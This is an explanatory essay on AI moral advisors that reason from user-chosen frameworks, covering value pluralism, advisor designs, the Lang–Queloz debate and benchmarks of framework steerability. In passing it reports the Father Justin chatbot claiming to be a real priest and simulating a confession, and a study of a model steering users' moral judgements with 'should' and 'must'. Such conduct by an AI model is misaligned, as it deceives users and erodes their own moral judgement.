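# AI moral advisors with user-chosen values: can different moral frameworks coexist without convergence?

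## What AI moral advisors are and what agreement between their users could mean

An AI moral advisor is a system that gives a person advice or questions about what they morally ought to do. Some of these systems reason from a value framework the user picks, which may be a set of principles, an order of priorities, or a whole tradition such as utilitarianism or Catholic teaching. The idea is appealing because the advice starts from premises the user already accepts. That also creates its main difficulty, because two people who pick different frameworks can put the same question to equally careful systems and get opposite answers. Whether they can still agree, and whether they need to, depends a good deal on what "agree" means.

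Suppose an aunt leaves two siblings, Maya and Tom, £10,000 on condition that they give it to charity and both sign for the gift. Maya's advisor follows Catholic social teaching, the doctrine on economic and social life that popes have developed since the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* of 1891. That teaching puts the needs of the poor first and holds that the people closest to a problem should deal with it where they can (the principle of subsidiarity). Her advisor recommends a hostel for homeless families in the siblings' home town, where parish volunteers do the work. Tom's advisor is utilitarian, so it looks for the gift that adds most to total wellbeing, counting a stranger's wellbeing as much as a neighbour's. It recommends mosquito nets for a region with heavy malaria, because the money prevents more death and illness there. Both advisors have their facts right and apply their frameworks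 soundly, though Catholic teaching would have allowed other recommendations.

### From a philosophers' proposal to everyday use

In 2015, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an influential early version of the idea, which they called "moral artificial intelligence". O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) describe two of its parts in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*. A "moral reasoning prompter" would take the user through questions, such as whether an act would cross a line they had promised not to cross, or whether they would feel shame afterwards. A "moral environment monitor" would watch for stress, lack of sleep and other conditions in which that user tends to reason badly. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) write that users would also rank or weight a ready-made list of values.

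Two years later, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) gave the artificial moral advisor its name in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that people fall short of their own standards for mundane reasons. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of. Software could gather the facts and apply the user's own principles to them. They also imagined Catholic and utilitarian versions, each with criteria from an expert in that approach, so Maya and Tom's situation was already implicit in the proposal. Lara and Deckers proposed a less directive "Socratic Assistant" that would test the user's beliefs in dialogue and leave the conclusion to the user.

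All of this was speculative. As late as 2022, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that no existing system let users tailor recommendations to their moral values in any fine-grained way. General-purpose chatbots changed that, more or less by accident, by letting users name a framework in one sentence. Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that he could ask one model for arguments in the style of Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, already describe language models as "increasingly deployed" as artificial moral advisors.

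Terwiesch and his colleagues compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times ethics column. In a blind test, randomly recruited participants preferred the chatbot's advice 59.6% of the time, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in the Scientific American article, that a quick rating is a poor test of an answer that took long thought. He has a point, because people can prefer advice that is wrong. Appiah explained the result by saying that the chatbot is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If he is right, a chatbot on its default settings pulls its users towards the middle of opinion, while one that follows a chosen framework could pull them away from it.

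The best recent figures on how many people ask AI for moral advice cover the wider category of personal advice. In Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), a survey of 2,189 online British adults aged 16 to 75, 18% said they had used AI for advice about personal problems or issues. More people could ask, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use AI chatbots. Usage records suggest that people would themselves label only a small share of their questions "ethics". Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of some 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot as personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those, and ethics was one of five topics that shared most of the rest. But a question about whether to leave a partner, which would count under relationships, is often a moral question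 too.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 695 US adults in which those who pray and attend services more also tend to seek moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples). Interest in machine advice therefore goes together with commitment to a definite tradition. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts real prompts by whether the user wanted a ready judgment ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") or material for forming their own ("What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?"). In over 90% of the prompts about how to interpret people or judge conduct, the user wanted a ready judgment.

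### Disagreement, relativism and pluralism

Maya and Tom's disagreement settles nothing about morality, because one of them may be wrong, as when two people disagree about the height of a mountain.

Relativism holds that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or group. For a relativist, "the siblings ought to fund the hostel" can be true by Maya's standards and false by Tom's, with no further fact about which of them is right.

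Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. Isaiah Berlin gave the view its best-known statement in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, but that more of one can mean less of another, and that no formula determines how much of one to give up for another. Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. A pluralist can think that Maya and Tom are each responding to something of real value, and still think that a third sibling who wanted to spend the money on dogfights would be mistaken.

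Joseph Raz described a test for whether two options are equal in value. Suppose a thoughtful person finds that neither the hostel nor the nets is the better gift. If the two were exactly equal, a small bonus, such as a donor adding £50 to anything the hostel receives, should make the hostel the better gift. Often it doesn't, even though the hostel with £50 extra is better than the hostel without it. Raz concluded that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either.

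Ruth Chang thinks this rules out comparison too early. Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, but it also applies to charities. A very bad local charity, plainly worse than the nets, could be improved in tiny steps until it is as good as the hostel. No single step seems big enough to make it impossible to compare with the nets, so the hostel and the nets must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang says they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". The weak spot is the premise about tiny steps, which looks like the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. John Broome prefers to say that in such cases it is vague which option is better.

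If Raz or Chang is right, two well-advised people can choose differently without either making an error, and an advisor that gives a single ranking hides a choice. Tom can't accept this account of his disagreement with Maya while he remains a strict utilitarian, because his framework measures everything on one scale, wellbeing. So a company that offers both frameworks takes no side on whether pluralism is true, and it could offer them for purely practical reasons.

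The offer doesn't commit anyone to relativism either. Giubilini and Savulescu call their advisor relativist, but only in the sense that each "you ought to do *x*" expands to "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do *x*". The expanded sentence can be true for everybody. Tom can grant that the hostel is a fine choice if Catholic teaching is correct, and still think the teaching is wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu regard relativism as indefensible. Many users would agree, since Zheng and colleagues cite survey work in which 61% of highly religious Americans took morality to be objective. Somebody who picks a Catholic advisor probably thinks the teaching is true for everyone, and telling her that she and her brother are each right by their own standards will not resolve their disagreement.

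### Reflective equilibrium

Choosing a moral framework from a menu is easier than endorsing it, partly because, as Liu and colleagues argue from moral psychology, people hold several competing values and weigh them differently from one situation to the next. The standard philosophical account of how a person could come to endorse a moral view is reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is a state in which a person's judgments about cases fit their general principles after each has been adjusted to the other.

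O'Neill and colleagues invented a diner called Flora, who cares about animals and doesn't know what to order. Suppose she adopts the principle that one should never eat factory-farmed meat, and then visits her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled her a factory-farmed chicken. Flora judges that it would be wrong to refuse. This judgment conflicts with her principle, so she has to revise one of them. She may decide that her judgment came only from fear of a scene, and refuse the chicken. Or she may narrow the principle to food she buys herself. She then tests the narrower principle on another case, such as whether she may eat any meat her colleagues order for the office. If that feels too convenient, she adjusts again. Once her judgments and principles fit, she has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium.

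To reach a wide equilibrium, Flora must also weigh rival moral views. A friend argues that animals have rights which no family feeling can override. Someone else says that only total suffering matters, and that eating one chicken that is already cooked adds nothing to it. Flora may end up with the view she started with, but her equilibrium is still wide because she has taken the alternatives seriously.

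Giubilini and Savulescu expect an advisor to help with both. A utilitarian user whose advisor recommends giving away half their income might decide to give a third and adjust their principles to match, or might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and consider other frameworks. If every answer comes from the framework the user began with, the advisor can help them reach a narrow equilibrium, but rival views have to come from other people or from a different setting of the advisor.

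Coherence also doesn't prove that a person's moral beliefs are true. Richard Brandt objected that someone who starts from prejudices can make them highly coherent. Each person also reaches their own equilibrium, so Maya and Tom could each reach a wide one and still disagree about the money. Whether reflection tends to bring such people into agreement is a question for formal models as much as for philosophy.

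### Four kinds of agreement

| Kind of agreement | What has to hold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same framework | Both people reason from the same principles, priorities or tradition | What to do, if they read the facts or the principles differently |
| Compatible commitments | Both people can keep all their commitments at once without contradiction | Which of the acceptable options to take |
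| Same verdict for different reasons | Both people endorse the same act, each from their own framework | Whether they will agree about the next case |
| Shared rules for living together | Both people accept the same procedures and limits for cases where they differ | Whether either of them thinks the outcome is right |

Maya and Tom have different moral frameworks. Convergence, the movement of different people towards the same moral view, would require one of them to change their view a lot, or both to change theirs somewhat, and nothing in their advisors' answers encourages such a change.

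Their commitments may still be compatible. Suppose Maya feels bound to give some of the money to people the family can know and stand by, and Tom feels bound to do the most good he can. Tom can't send all £10,000 to the nets, because Maya has to sign. If an even split is the most she will agree to, giving £5,000 to each charity is the most good he can do, and it also keeps her commitment. But if Tom's commitment is never to put his name to a gift that does less good than another charity could do with the same money, no gift satisfies them both. Whether users' commitments are compatible therefore depends partly on how strictly an advisor states what its user's values require. An advisor that turns every preference into a duty will produce contradictions that the user's actual values did not contain.

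Both advisors could recommend a third charity, such as a group of church-run clinics that treat children for malaria at a cost per life saved close to that of the nets. Maya's advisor can recommend the clinics because they serve the very poor and the local community runs them. Tom's can recommend them because of their cost per life saved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about agreements like this, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. Such agreements can be fragile. If the price of the drugs triples, Tom's advisor will switch back to the nets, but Maya's may still recommend the clinics.

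Even without such a charity, the siblings can agree on rules. Each has the final say over half the money, each shows the other their advisor's reasoning, and neither misstates the figures. Maya might accept these terms because she owes her brother respect, and Tom because a long quarrel would do more harm than good. Rawls called it an overlapping consensus when people support shared political principles from within their own moral doctrines. People can also accept terms merely to keep the peace. Either way, the rules work when the verdicts differ.

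So one pair of advisors can leave its users with different frameworks and still allow them to hold compatible commitments, reach the same verdict and agree on fair terms. Sharing a framework would not have guaranteed a decision, since two utilitarians with different estimates of what nets achieve could still disagree about what to do with £10,000.

The siblings' disagreement is easier to resolve because money can be divided. If they were instead deciding whether to withdraw treatment from their dying father, they could not split the decision. A compatible option might not exist, and the two advisors might never give the same verdict. Any agreement would then depend on whether Maya and Tom could both accept a rule about who decides.

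## How a user's values get into an advisor

Before Maya or Tom could ask their advisors anything, somebody had to turn "Catholic social teaching" and "utilitarianism" into instructions that software can apply. There are several ways to do this, and each captures some of a person's values and misses others.

### Giubilini and Savulescu's design

Giubilini and Savulescu base their advisor on an ordinary restaurant app, which takes in information about a city, models it as a map, and displays the places that fit the user's criteria (close, cheap, decent food). They then add a moral criterion. If a user says they care about animals, the advisor checks which nearby restaurants serve no meat, or only meat from non-intensive farms. It ranks the restaurants by how closely they fit and returns advice in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this one". The user can also see the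 lower-ranked options. If there are several criteria, the advisor also needs a weight for each. A strict utilitarian's version would consider only expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Another user's version might weigh expected utility against a religious duty.

In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, the user's values determine which facts the advisor gathers. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral judgments by the reactions of an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact. Software can't collect every fact, so the advisor uses the user's values to choose which ones are worth collecting. Tom's advisor looks up deaths prevented per pound and has no reason to find out who runs the hostel. Maya's finds out who does the work, and may never look up the malaria figures. The siblings can therefore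 end up with different facts as well as different principles, even though all the facts are correct. They can resolve that part of their disagreement fairly easily by reading what each other's advisor found, but first they have to realise that the two advisors looked for different things.

Some people know which tradition they belong to but not what it requires. They may want to be good Catholics, for example, but not know which principle applies to a difficult case. Giubilini and Savulescu meant their expert-built versions for such people. One expert's criteria would serve every user of the Catholic version, within limits that apply to all users. The choice of expert matters a great deal because Catholic theologians disagree on questions such as how much a comfortable family must give away. Whoever writes the criteria decides the answer for users who may not know about the disagreement.

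Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest two ways of linking users to each other. A user could share the advisor with a partner or close friends, so that it reminds someone booking a restaurant table that their partner is vegetarian. Or the advisor could learn from the choices of other people with similar values. If Tom shared his advisor with Maya, it would bring up her concerns whenever his decisions affected her. Learning from other utilitarians would instead improve its utilitarian advice, but it would probably get less input from Maya.

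They reject relativism, yet they call a relativistic advisor "a practical first step towards non-relativism" because it can start from a person's own code and then develop it. The advisor would show the full consequences of acting on the code, suggest other actions or values, and report what admired moral figures chose in similar situations. Eventually it might even try to persuade the person.

The first part of this is plausible, since people do revise a principle when they see what it would require them to do. The later parts require a source for the other values the advisor suggests, which the design doesn't specify. Maya and Tom would name different people as moral examples. If the designers pick the examples, the advisor is no longer working from the user's values, but if the user picks them, they will mostly confirm what the user already thinks. So the design gives no reason to expect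 Maya and Tom to reach the same view, unless seeing the consequences of their principles happens to move them both in the same direction.

### Picking a ready-made framework

The quickest way for a user to give an advisor values is to choose a framework from a list. This gives the user what a tradition has worked out over centuries, which is more than anyone could write out in a settings page. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls systems of this kind generic advisors and mentions Father Justin, a Catholic one that offers advice about the faith and debates its doctrines. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Church teaching, launched it in April 2024 as an animated priest. Within days the organisation removed the title and the clerical collar, because the chatbot had told users that it was a real priest and had simulated hearing a confession.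 Catholic teaching reserves absolution to ordained priests, so the chatbot broke a rule of the tradition it was meant to explain. Magisterium AI, another Catholic service, answers from Church documents without posing as a priest, and it cites them so that users can check whether the Church teaches what the answer claims.

Lang's other example is DigiDan, a version of the language model GPT-3 that Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same questions, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five. Experts on his work picked correctly about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing. Lang finds this promising, but Dennett is a favourable case because few people have written as much or as systematically. Sounding like him is also easier than reasoning as he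 would about something new.

Lang has three complaints about generic advisors. First, nobody has a reason to choose one unless they already half believe its doctrine. Second, the fit is rarely exact, since most people value many things and weigh them in their own way. A Catholic who accepts the Church's teaching on poverty but doubts its teaching on contraception has no setting that fits. Third, the advisor never changes, so however long someone uses it, it will answer their new doubts by defending the doctrine.

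The last complaint depends on why the person chose the framework. If Maya picked the Catholic advisor because it was the closest match to her own opinions, an advisor that can't adapt as those opinions change will serve her badly. But she may have picked it because she thinks the Church is a better judge than she is. In that case, an advisor that adapted to her doubts would fail to do what she chose it for.

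### Answering questions about cases

Giubilini and Savulescu point out that most people are not "utilitarian" or "Kantian" and may not know the words. They suggest that an advisor could ask such a person what seems right in various situations, store the answers and work out rules from them.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned rules from a professional medical ethicist's judgments. The ethicist reads a scenario, such as a patient refusing treatment. She scores how strongly each possible response bears on four duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, to do good and to be just. She then marks the response she thinks is right overall. The program searches for a rule that reproduces all her verdicts from her scores, and applies it to new cases. One rule it learned was roughly that a doctor should challenge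 a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and going along with it would either cause harm or give up a large benefit.

This approach captures the judgment of someone who has no moral theory, and it produces a rule they can read and argue with. Its main weakness is that every case needs one definite answer, so MedEthEx can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, and it would struggle with one person who is torn or whose answers change from day to day. Most people would present this problem if Liu and colleagues are right that people weigh their values differently from one situation to the next.

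A handful of answers will also fit many different rules. Suppose Maya says that she prefers the hostel to the nets, and that she would rather sit with a sick neighbour than send a cheque to a hospital. Both answers fit the rule "help the people near you", but they also fit "give your time as well as your money". The two rules give different advice when a friend asks her to spend a month volunteering at a clinic abroad, and her answers don't settle which one the advisor should use. The advisor can ask her, but only if it notices that her answers leave this open, and only in the terms its designers provided. A user who cares most about loyalty could not enter it in MedEthEx, because it isn't one of the system's four duties.

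### Inference from a person's own writing

Seven years after the original proposal, Giubilini and Savulescu joined three others in criticising it. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they object that an advisor which works from stated principles treats a person's morality as fixed. In their view, people often discover what they value by looking at what they have chosen, and those choices also change their values. In their example, an environmentalist who cares about her carbon footprint has family a long flight away. She may not know whether the environment or her family is more central to who she is until she has to decide about the trip.

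Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, would fine-tune a language model on material that the user selects. This could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and perhaps records of behaviour. The model would infer the user's values, and how they have shifted, from this material. It might pick up patterns that close friends can see but the user can't. The model could run on the user's own device, which would ease O'Neill and colleagues' worry about how sensitive such moral data is.

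That is an advantage over a questionnaire, but the record of what people do includes their lapses. If the environmentalist flies home six times a year and regrets it every time, she may value her family above the climate, or she may be failing to live by her own standards. Her bookings look the same either way, and her posts don't settle it, because people write posts for an audience. Lang recommends combining behavioural data with what users say about themselves, on the grounds that data leaves things out and people sometimes deceive themselves. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell the advisor which to believe when the two conflict. Behavioural data can also be out of date. Someone who lost her faith last month has ten years of devout writing behind her, and unless the system knows what happened, it will keep advising her as a believer.

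In ordinary chatbot use, the user's values may not get into the advisor at all, though all three routes assume that they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI model, describes conversations about spending, dating, careers and drug use in which the model told users what they "should" and "must" do without referring them back to their own values. The conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than two hundred. Users kept asking for permission ("is this okay"), accepted the model's judgements about whether their behaviour was healthy or sick, and often adopted its moral vocabulary as their own standard, so in these cases values were moving from the advisor to the user.

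### Can software work out what a person should do?

Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives reasons to doubt that an advisor could work out what Maya should do next, even from a complete record of her past commitments. Queloz starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a web. If so, a language model can fill the gaps in its training data by inference. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a single x sits on a noughts-and-crosses grid. If you know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out without being told that it isn't in the right-hand column.

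Queloz argues that if value pluralism is true, truths about values don't fit together the way truths about geography do. Suppose the advisor knows that Maya once put honesty above kindness by telling a friend a painful truth. Now she is wondering whether to tell her dying father how little time he has. If honesty and kindness were amounts of the same thing, her earlier choice would be evidence of how to weigh one against the other. If they are incommensurable, there is no fixed weighting, and she has to judge afresh which matters more here. When two beliefs about geography conflict, a sensible person gives up the wrong one, but Maya will still regret going against the value she overrules, and may have a reason to apologise or make amends.

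Queloz develops a further argument from Bernard Williams. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can get a complete list of the considerations on each side, and even a verdict on what those considerations favour. They still have to ask "what should I do, given all that?", and the answer depends on what is most important to them, and nobody else can answer for them. Even someone who resolves to do whatever the software recommends has to decide when and how to do it.

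These arguments limit what an advisor can do, but they don't rule out a personalised one. Queloz makes the first argument conditional on pluralism, so it doesn't apply to a strict utilitarian like Tom. For pluralists, it shows that Maya's next decision doesn't follow from her earlier ones, but not that the decision is unpredictable. Tom, who has known her all her life, could probably guess right quite often. In a later exchange that Lang quotes, Queloz replies that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". He is right that a correct prediction would not make the decision for her. But he also grants that this would be true even if all values formed a neat system, and that software can usefully remind people of considerations they had overlooked. So Maya can't hand the decision over to an advisor, but she can still ask it what she has said about honesty in the past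 and what else she ought to think about.

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, shares Queloz's premises about how personal moral decisions are, but favours generalist advisors over personalized ones. This makes sense if working out what matters to you is part of how you grow morally. Software that infers your values from your records does some of that work for you, and it tends to lead you back to the person you already were. In Live Science's *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger also warns that people who constantly use AI to find the music, career or political candidate they like may forget how to do it themselves.

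Queloz agreed that the point counts against personalisation, but replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that it limits generalist advisors too. His earlier paper suggests why. A generalist advisor can say what anyone in Maya's position ought to do, but that doesn't yet answer what she should do. A generalist advisor isn't necessarily neutral, either. Lang doubts that even an advisor that only asks questions could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that nobody yet knows how to build such systems so that they don't influence people without their knowledge.

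Queloz's argument is the stronger one. The threat to a person's moral growth comes from getting a finished answer, which an advisor can give with or without information about the user. A chatbot with no such information can still tell people what they "must" do, while an advisor with detailed information about Maya could point out that she always forgets about people she can't see. Leuenberger's objection holds against software that gives people their own predicted verdicts, but it is much weaker against software that uses information about them to make them think harder.

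### When the user's values seem to change

Lang defends personalised advisors but raises a difficulty for them. He imagines an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are now and one of their "aspirational self", the person they would like to become. All its advice aims to narrow the gap between the two. Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to the diet, and a generous host offers them a meat dish. When they ask what to do, the advisor reminds them of their aim, and they reply that they don't hold that aim at all.

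In Lang's account, the advice always points from the user's present self towards the self they aspire to be, but the advisor must decide whether to keep the values it has on file or accept the user's correction. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that always keeps the values on file ("drops anchor") will fail people who have sincerely changed, while one that always accepts the correction ("chases the horizon") will help users talk themselves out of anything difficult.

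There are three possible explanations for what the vegetarian said. The advisor may have misunderstood the vegetarian's values from the start, in which case the vegetarian will probably say that they never held this one. They may have changed, and will say that they no longer hold it. Or they may still hold it and be making excuses, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. But someone making excuses will also say "never" or "no longer". The same difficulty affects the example of the utilitarian who decides that giving away half their income is too much to ask. Giubilini and Savulescu took that as progress towards reflective equilibrium. Lang points out that the utilitarian could equally have found the duty expensive and concluded that it wasn't a duty.

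His solution is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user each give reasons and can challenge the other's. The advisor might ask the reluctant utilitarian whether they used to believe the theory, what they felt when it suggested the donation, and whether they had met other commitments that once seemed too demanding. A large, sudden change in values needs more explanation than a small one with an obvious motive, and the advisor doesn't revise its picture of the user until it has heard a reason. If the evidence is inconclusive, it leaves that picture unchanged for now. Users have to prove only that they really hold their new values, not that those values are correct.

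This seems like the right way to conduct a conversation, and it is roughly what a good friend does, but it is less convincing as a way of telling a change of heart from an excuse. Lang suggests that a sense of having betrayed oneself points to akrasia, and that feeling estranged from the old value points to real change. But people who have left a strict religion often feel guilty for years about breaking rules they no longer believe in. Lang acknowledges this problem, citing Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery although it is the best thing he does. Lang treats the feelings as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, which is fair, but most of that other evidence comes from the same user whose word is in doubt. He also says that the advisor's judgments need to be reliable, but so far he has only described how it would reach them.

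Co-reasoning also does little to bring users closer to each other. To the objection that a personalised advisor would isolate people with their own opinions, Lang replies that many advisors would encourage their users to seek other influences, because many people's aspirations require it. Someone who wants to be a better father, for example, would be told to listen to his family. If a user aspires to radical self-reliance and becomes insular, Lang says, the fault lies with the aspiration. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but Lang thereby concedes that whether Tom ever hears Maya's side would depend on whether he already wanted to.

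### Who controls the advisor

Queloz's next objection was political. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), his commentary on Lang, draws on the "liberalism of fear" of the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that a liberal society should worry about preventing the worst abuses of power before pursuing the greatest good. On this view, an advisor that knows a person's hopes and weaknesses in detail is above all a tool that someone more powerful could use against them. Queloz proposes three constraints. Protection from domination should come before helping people meet their aspirations, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisors work by, and some civic burdens should fall on everyone, however they have personalised their advisors.

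In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) argues that the kind of advisor he describes would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could therefore influence it only through the basic assumptions it needs to work, such as rules of logic and a theory of how values change, and its makers could disclose those assumptions.

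This reply fails because it describes an honest advisor, while Queloz worries that the people who build advisors may not be honest. Lang concedes that it would be hard to verify that a "personalised" advisor isn't a Trojan horse for somebody else's values. Closing off outside information once someone starts using the advisor would also come rather late because, as his first paper acknowledges, language models already have values from their training and their developers' instructions.

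Queloz also argues that co-reasoning is less equal than it sounds, because in a dispute about what you really value, the advisor can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". Lang accepts this description but sees no problem with it. If thirty friends and relatives all told you that your new opinion was out of character, or if you found the same pattern in your own diaries, Lang thinks you should take that seriously.

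Lang is right that if Maya claims she never cared about the parish, the 132 occasions are a good reason to think she is mistaken. But they are a poor guide to whether she has changed, because any real change of heart will at first conflict with her record. The thirty friends also give thirty separate accounts, and Maya can read her whole diary, while the advisor gives a single account based on occasions it selects. Lang's comparison would be much closer if she could search the whole record herself, including the days that count against the advisor's account.

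Their last disagreement is about whether personalised advice makes people less political. Queloz fears that it will turn injustices into matters for self-improvement, so that a worker whose employer underpays the whole staff gets help with budgeting and resilience. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since an advisor would help someone who cares about politics to think politically and would help someone who seeks detachment to find it. Lang is right that personalisation has no built-in tendency to make people less political, but Queloz has in mind a worker who has never thought of low pay as a political matter, and that worker is unlikely to list it among their aspirations.

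Lang accepts the priority of non-domination and, with some reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants, that the public should be able to contest an advisor's norms. He rejects the civic burdens because an advisor that pressed them on an unwilling user would no longer be personalised. He is right by his own definition, but the siblings' case shows a drawback. One of the terms they could agree on was that neither would misstate the figures. If Tom's advisor serves only Tom's aspirations, it will hold him to that term only if those aspirations already include honesty towards his sister. Maya can count on it whatever Tom aspires to only if the rule comes from somewhere other than Tom's settings.

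## Whether a language model can keep to the values it is given

Even if Tom's settings describe his values correctly, the model behind his advisor might not reason from them. It could give him much the same advice as everyone else and just mention "total wellbeing" here and there. If both advisors then recommended the church-run clinics, he and Maya would conclude that two moral traditions support the same gift, when the tendencies of a single model might have produced both answers.

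### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.) It would give anyone who asked about the £10,000 the reasons for choosing the hostel, the nets and perhaps a few other gifts. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user names, so it would argue for the hostel when Maya asked and for the nets when Tom asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 70% of British adults preferred the hostel, a model matched to them would recommend it 70% of the time.

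Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision puts a fringe view on a level with a well-supported one. Distributional pluralism copies the opinions of a population, including the harmful ones, in proportion to how common they are. It suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a person making a decision, because getting a single answer from it is like asking a random passer-by. Maya and Tom need steerable pluralism. Its main danger, according to Sorensen and colleagues, is that a broad label such as "Catholic" produces a stereotype of the people it describes.

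Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that the usual training makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. People rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly, which pulls it towards an average preference. But a model whose default answers cover a narrow range could still follow instructions well, so steerability needs separate tests.

### Ways of setting a framework

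The simplest way to give a model values is with a prompt, such as "answer as an act utilitarian", perhaps with a definition. The user can change the prompt at any time, but the model's training determines whatever the prompt leaves out, such as whether future people count.

A value profile lists values with weights, for example care first, then honesty, then loyalty. It can describe someone who fits no school of ethics, but it doesn't specify how to act on those values, so people who all put care first could still reason differently. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, give the example of caring about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means no matter how much harm that would prevent, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

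Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the framework being applied. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based versions of one small model. The training examples included prompts that tend to draw harmful answers, paired with answers revised to fit a written constitution for each version. One prompt asked whether morning or night would be a better time to steal from a convenience store. Almost every moral theory condemns the theft, so this example teaches a model very little about where the theories disagree. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) covers a more demanding kind of training, in which models had to resolve dilemmas "strictly" within one of five frameworks. This made the models more decisive but also easier to sway, so Tom could get a firm utilitarian verdict from such an advisor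 and then talk it out of that verdict.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that fit a model to one user or group from very few examples, often by training a second model to score answers as that user would. These methods have the same problem as Maya's questionnaire, because a few preferences are compatible with many different rules.

A developer can also build a separate model for each community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, Modular Pluralism, in which community models work alongside a general one. To produce a single answer, the system needs another model to summarise what the community models wrote, and that model's own tendencies can remove differences between them. Maya could consult the Catholic model directly, without the summary.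 She would then depend on its training data, and a model trained on what Catholics write online will pick up their politics and tone along with their doctrine.

### How well models follow a named theory

Relatively few studies have tested whether a language model can keep to the values it is given. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence. All but one looked at the verdicts models reach, but only 13 looked at whether a user can steer them.

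*MoReBench* (2025) includes one of the more detailed tests since then. Models had to reason within one of five theories: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism or David Gauthier's contractarianism. Contractualism bases morality on principles nobody could reasonably reject, while contractarianism bases it on rules self-interested people would agree to. Moral philosophers wrote marking criteria for 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory, and a language model checked the tested models' reasoning against them. The average score was 65.9% for Kantian reasoning and 64.8% for utilitarian, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism.

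The differences between models were much larger. In virtue ethics, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B scored 74.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9%. If that gap is real, the quality of an Aristotelian advisor depends heavily on which model it runs on. But the lower figure may be misleading, because *MoReBench* mainly scores the reasoning that models produce before they answer, and many commercial models provide only a summary of that reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning also scored badly on the benchmark's general dilemmas, which name no theory. Yet *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that its final answers to a sample of 100 of those dilemmas scored 71.9%, slightly higher than those of the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

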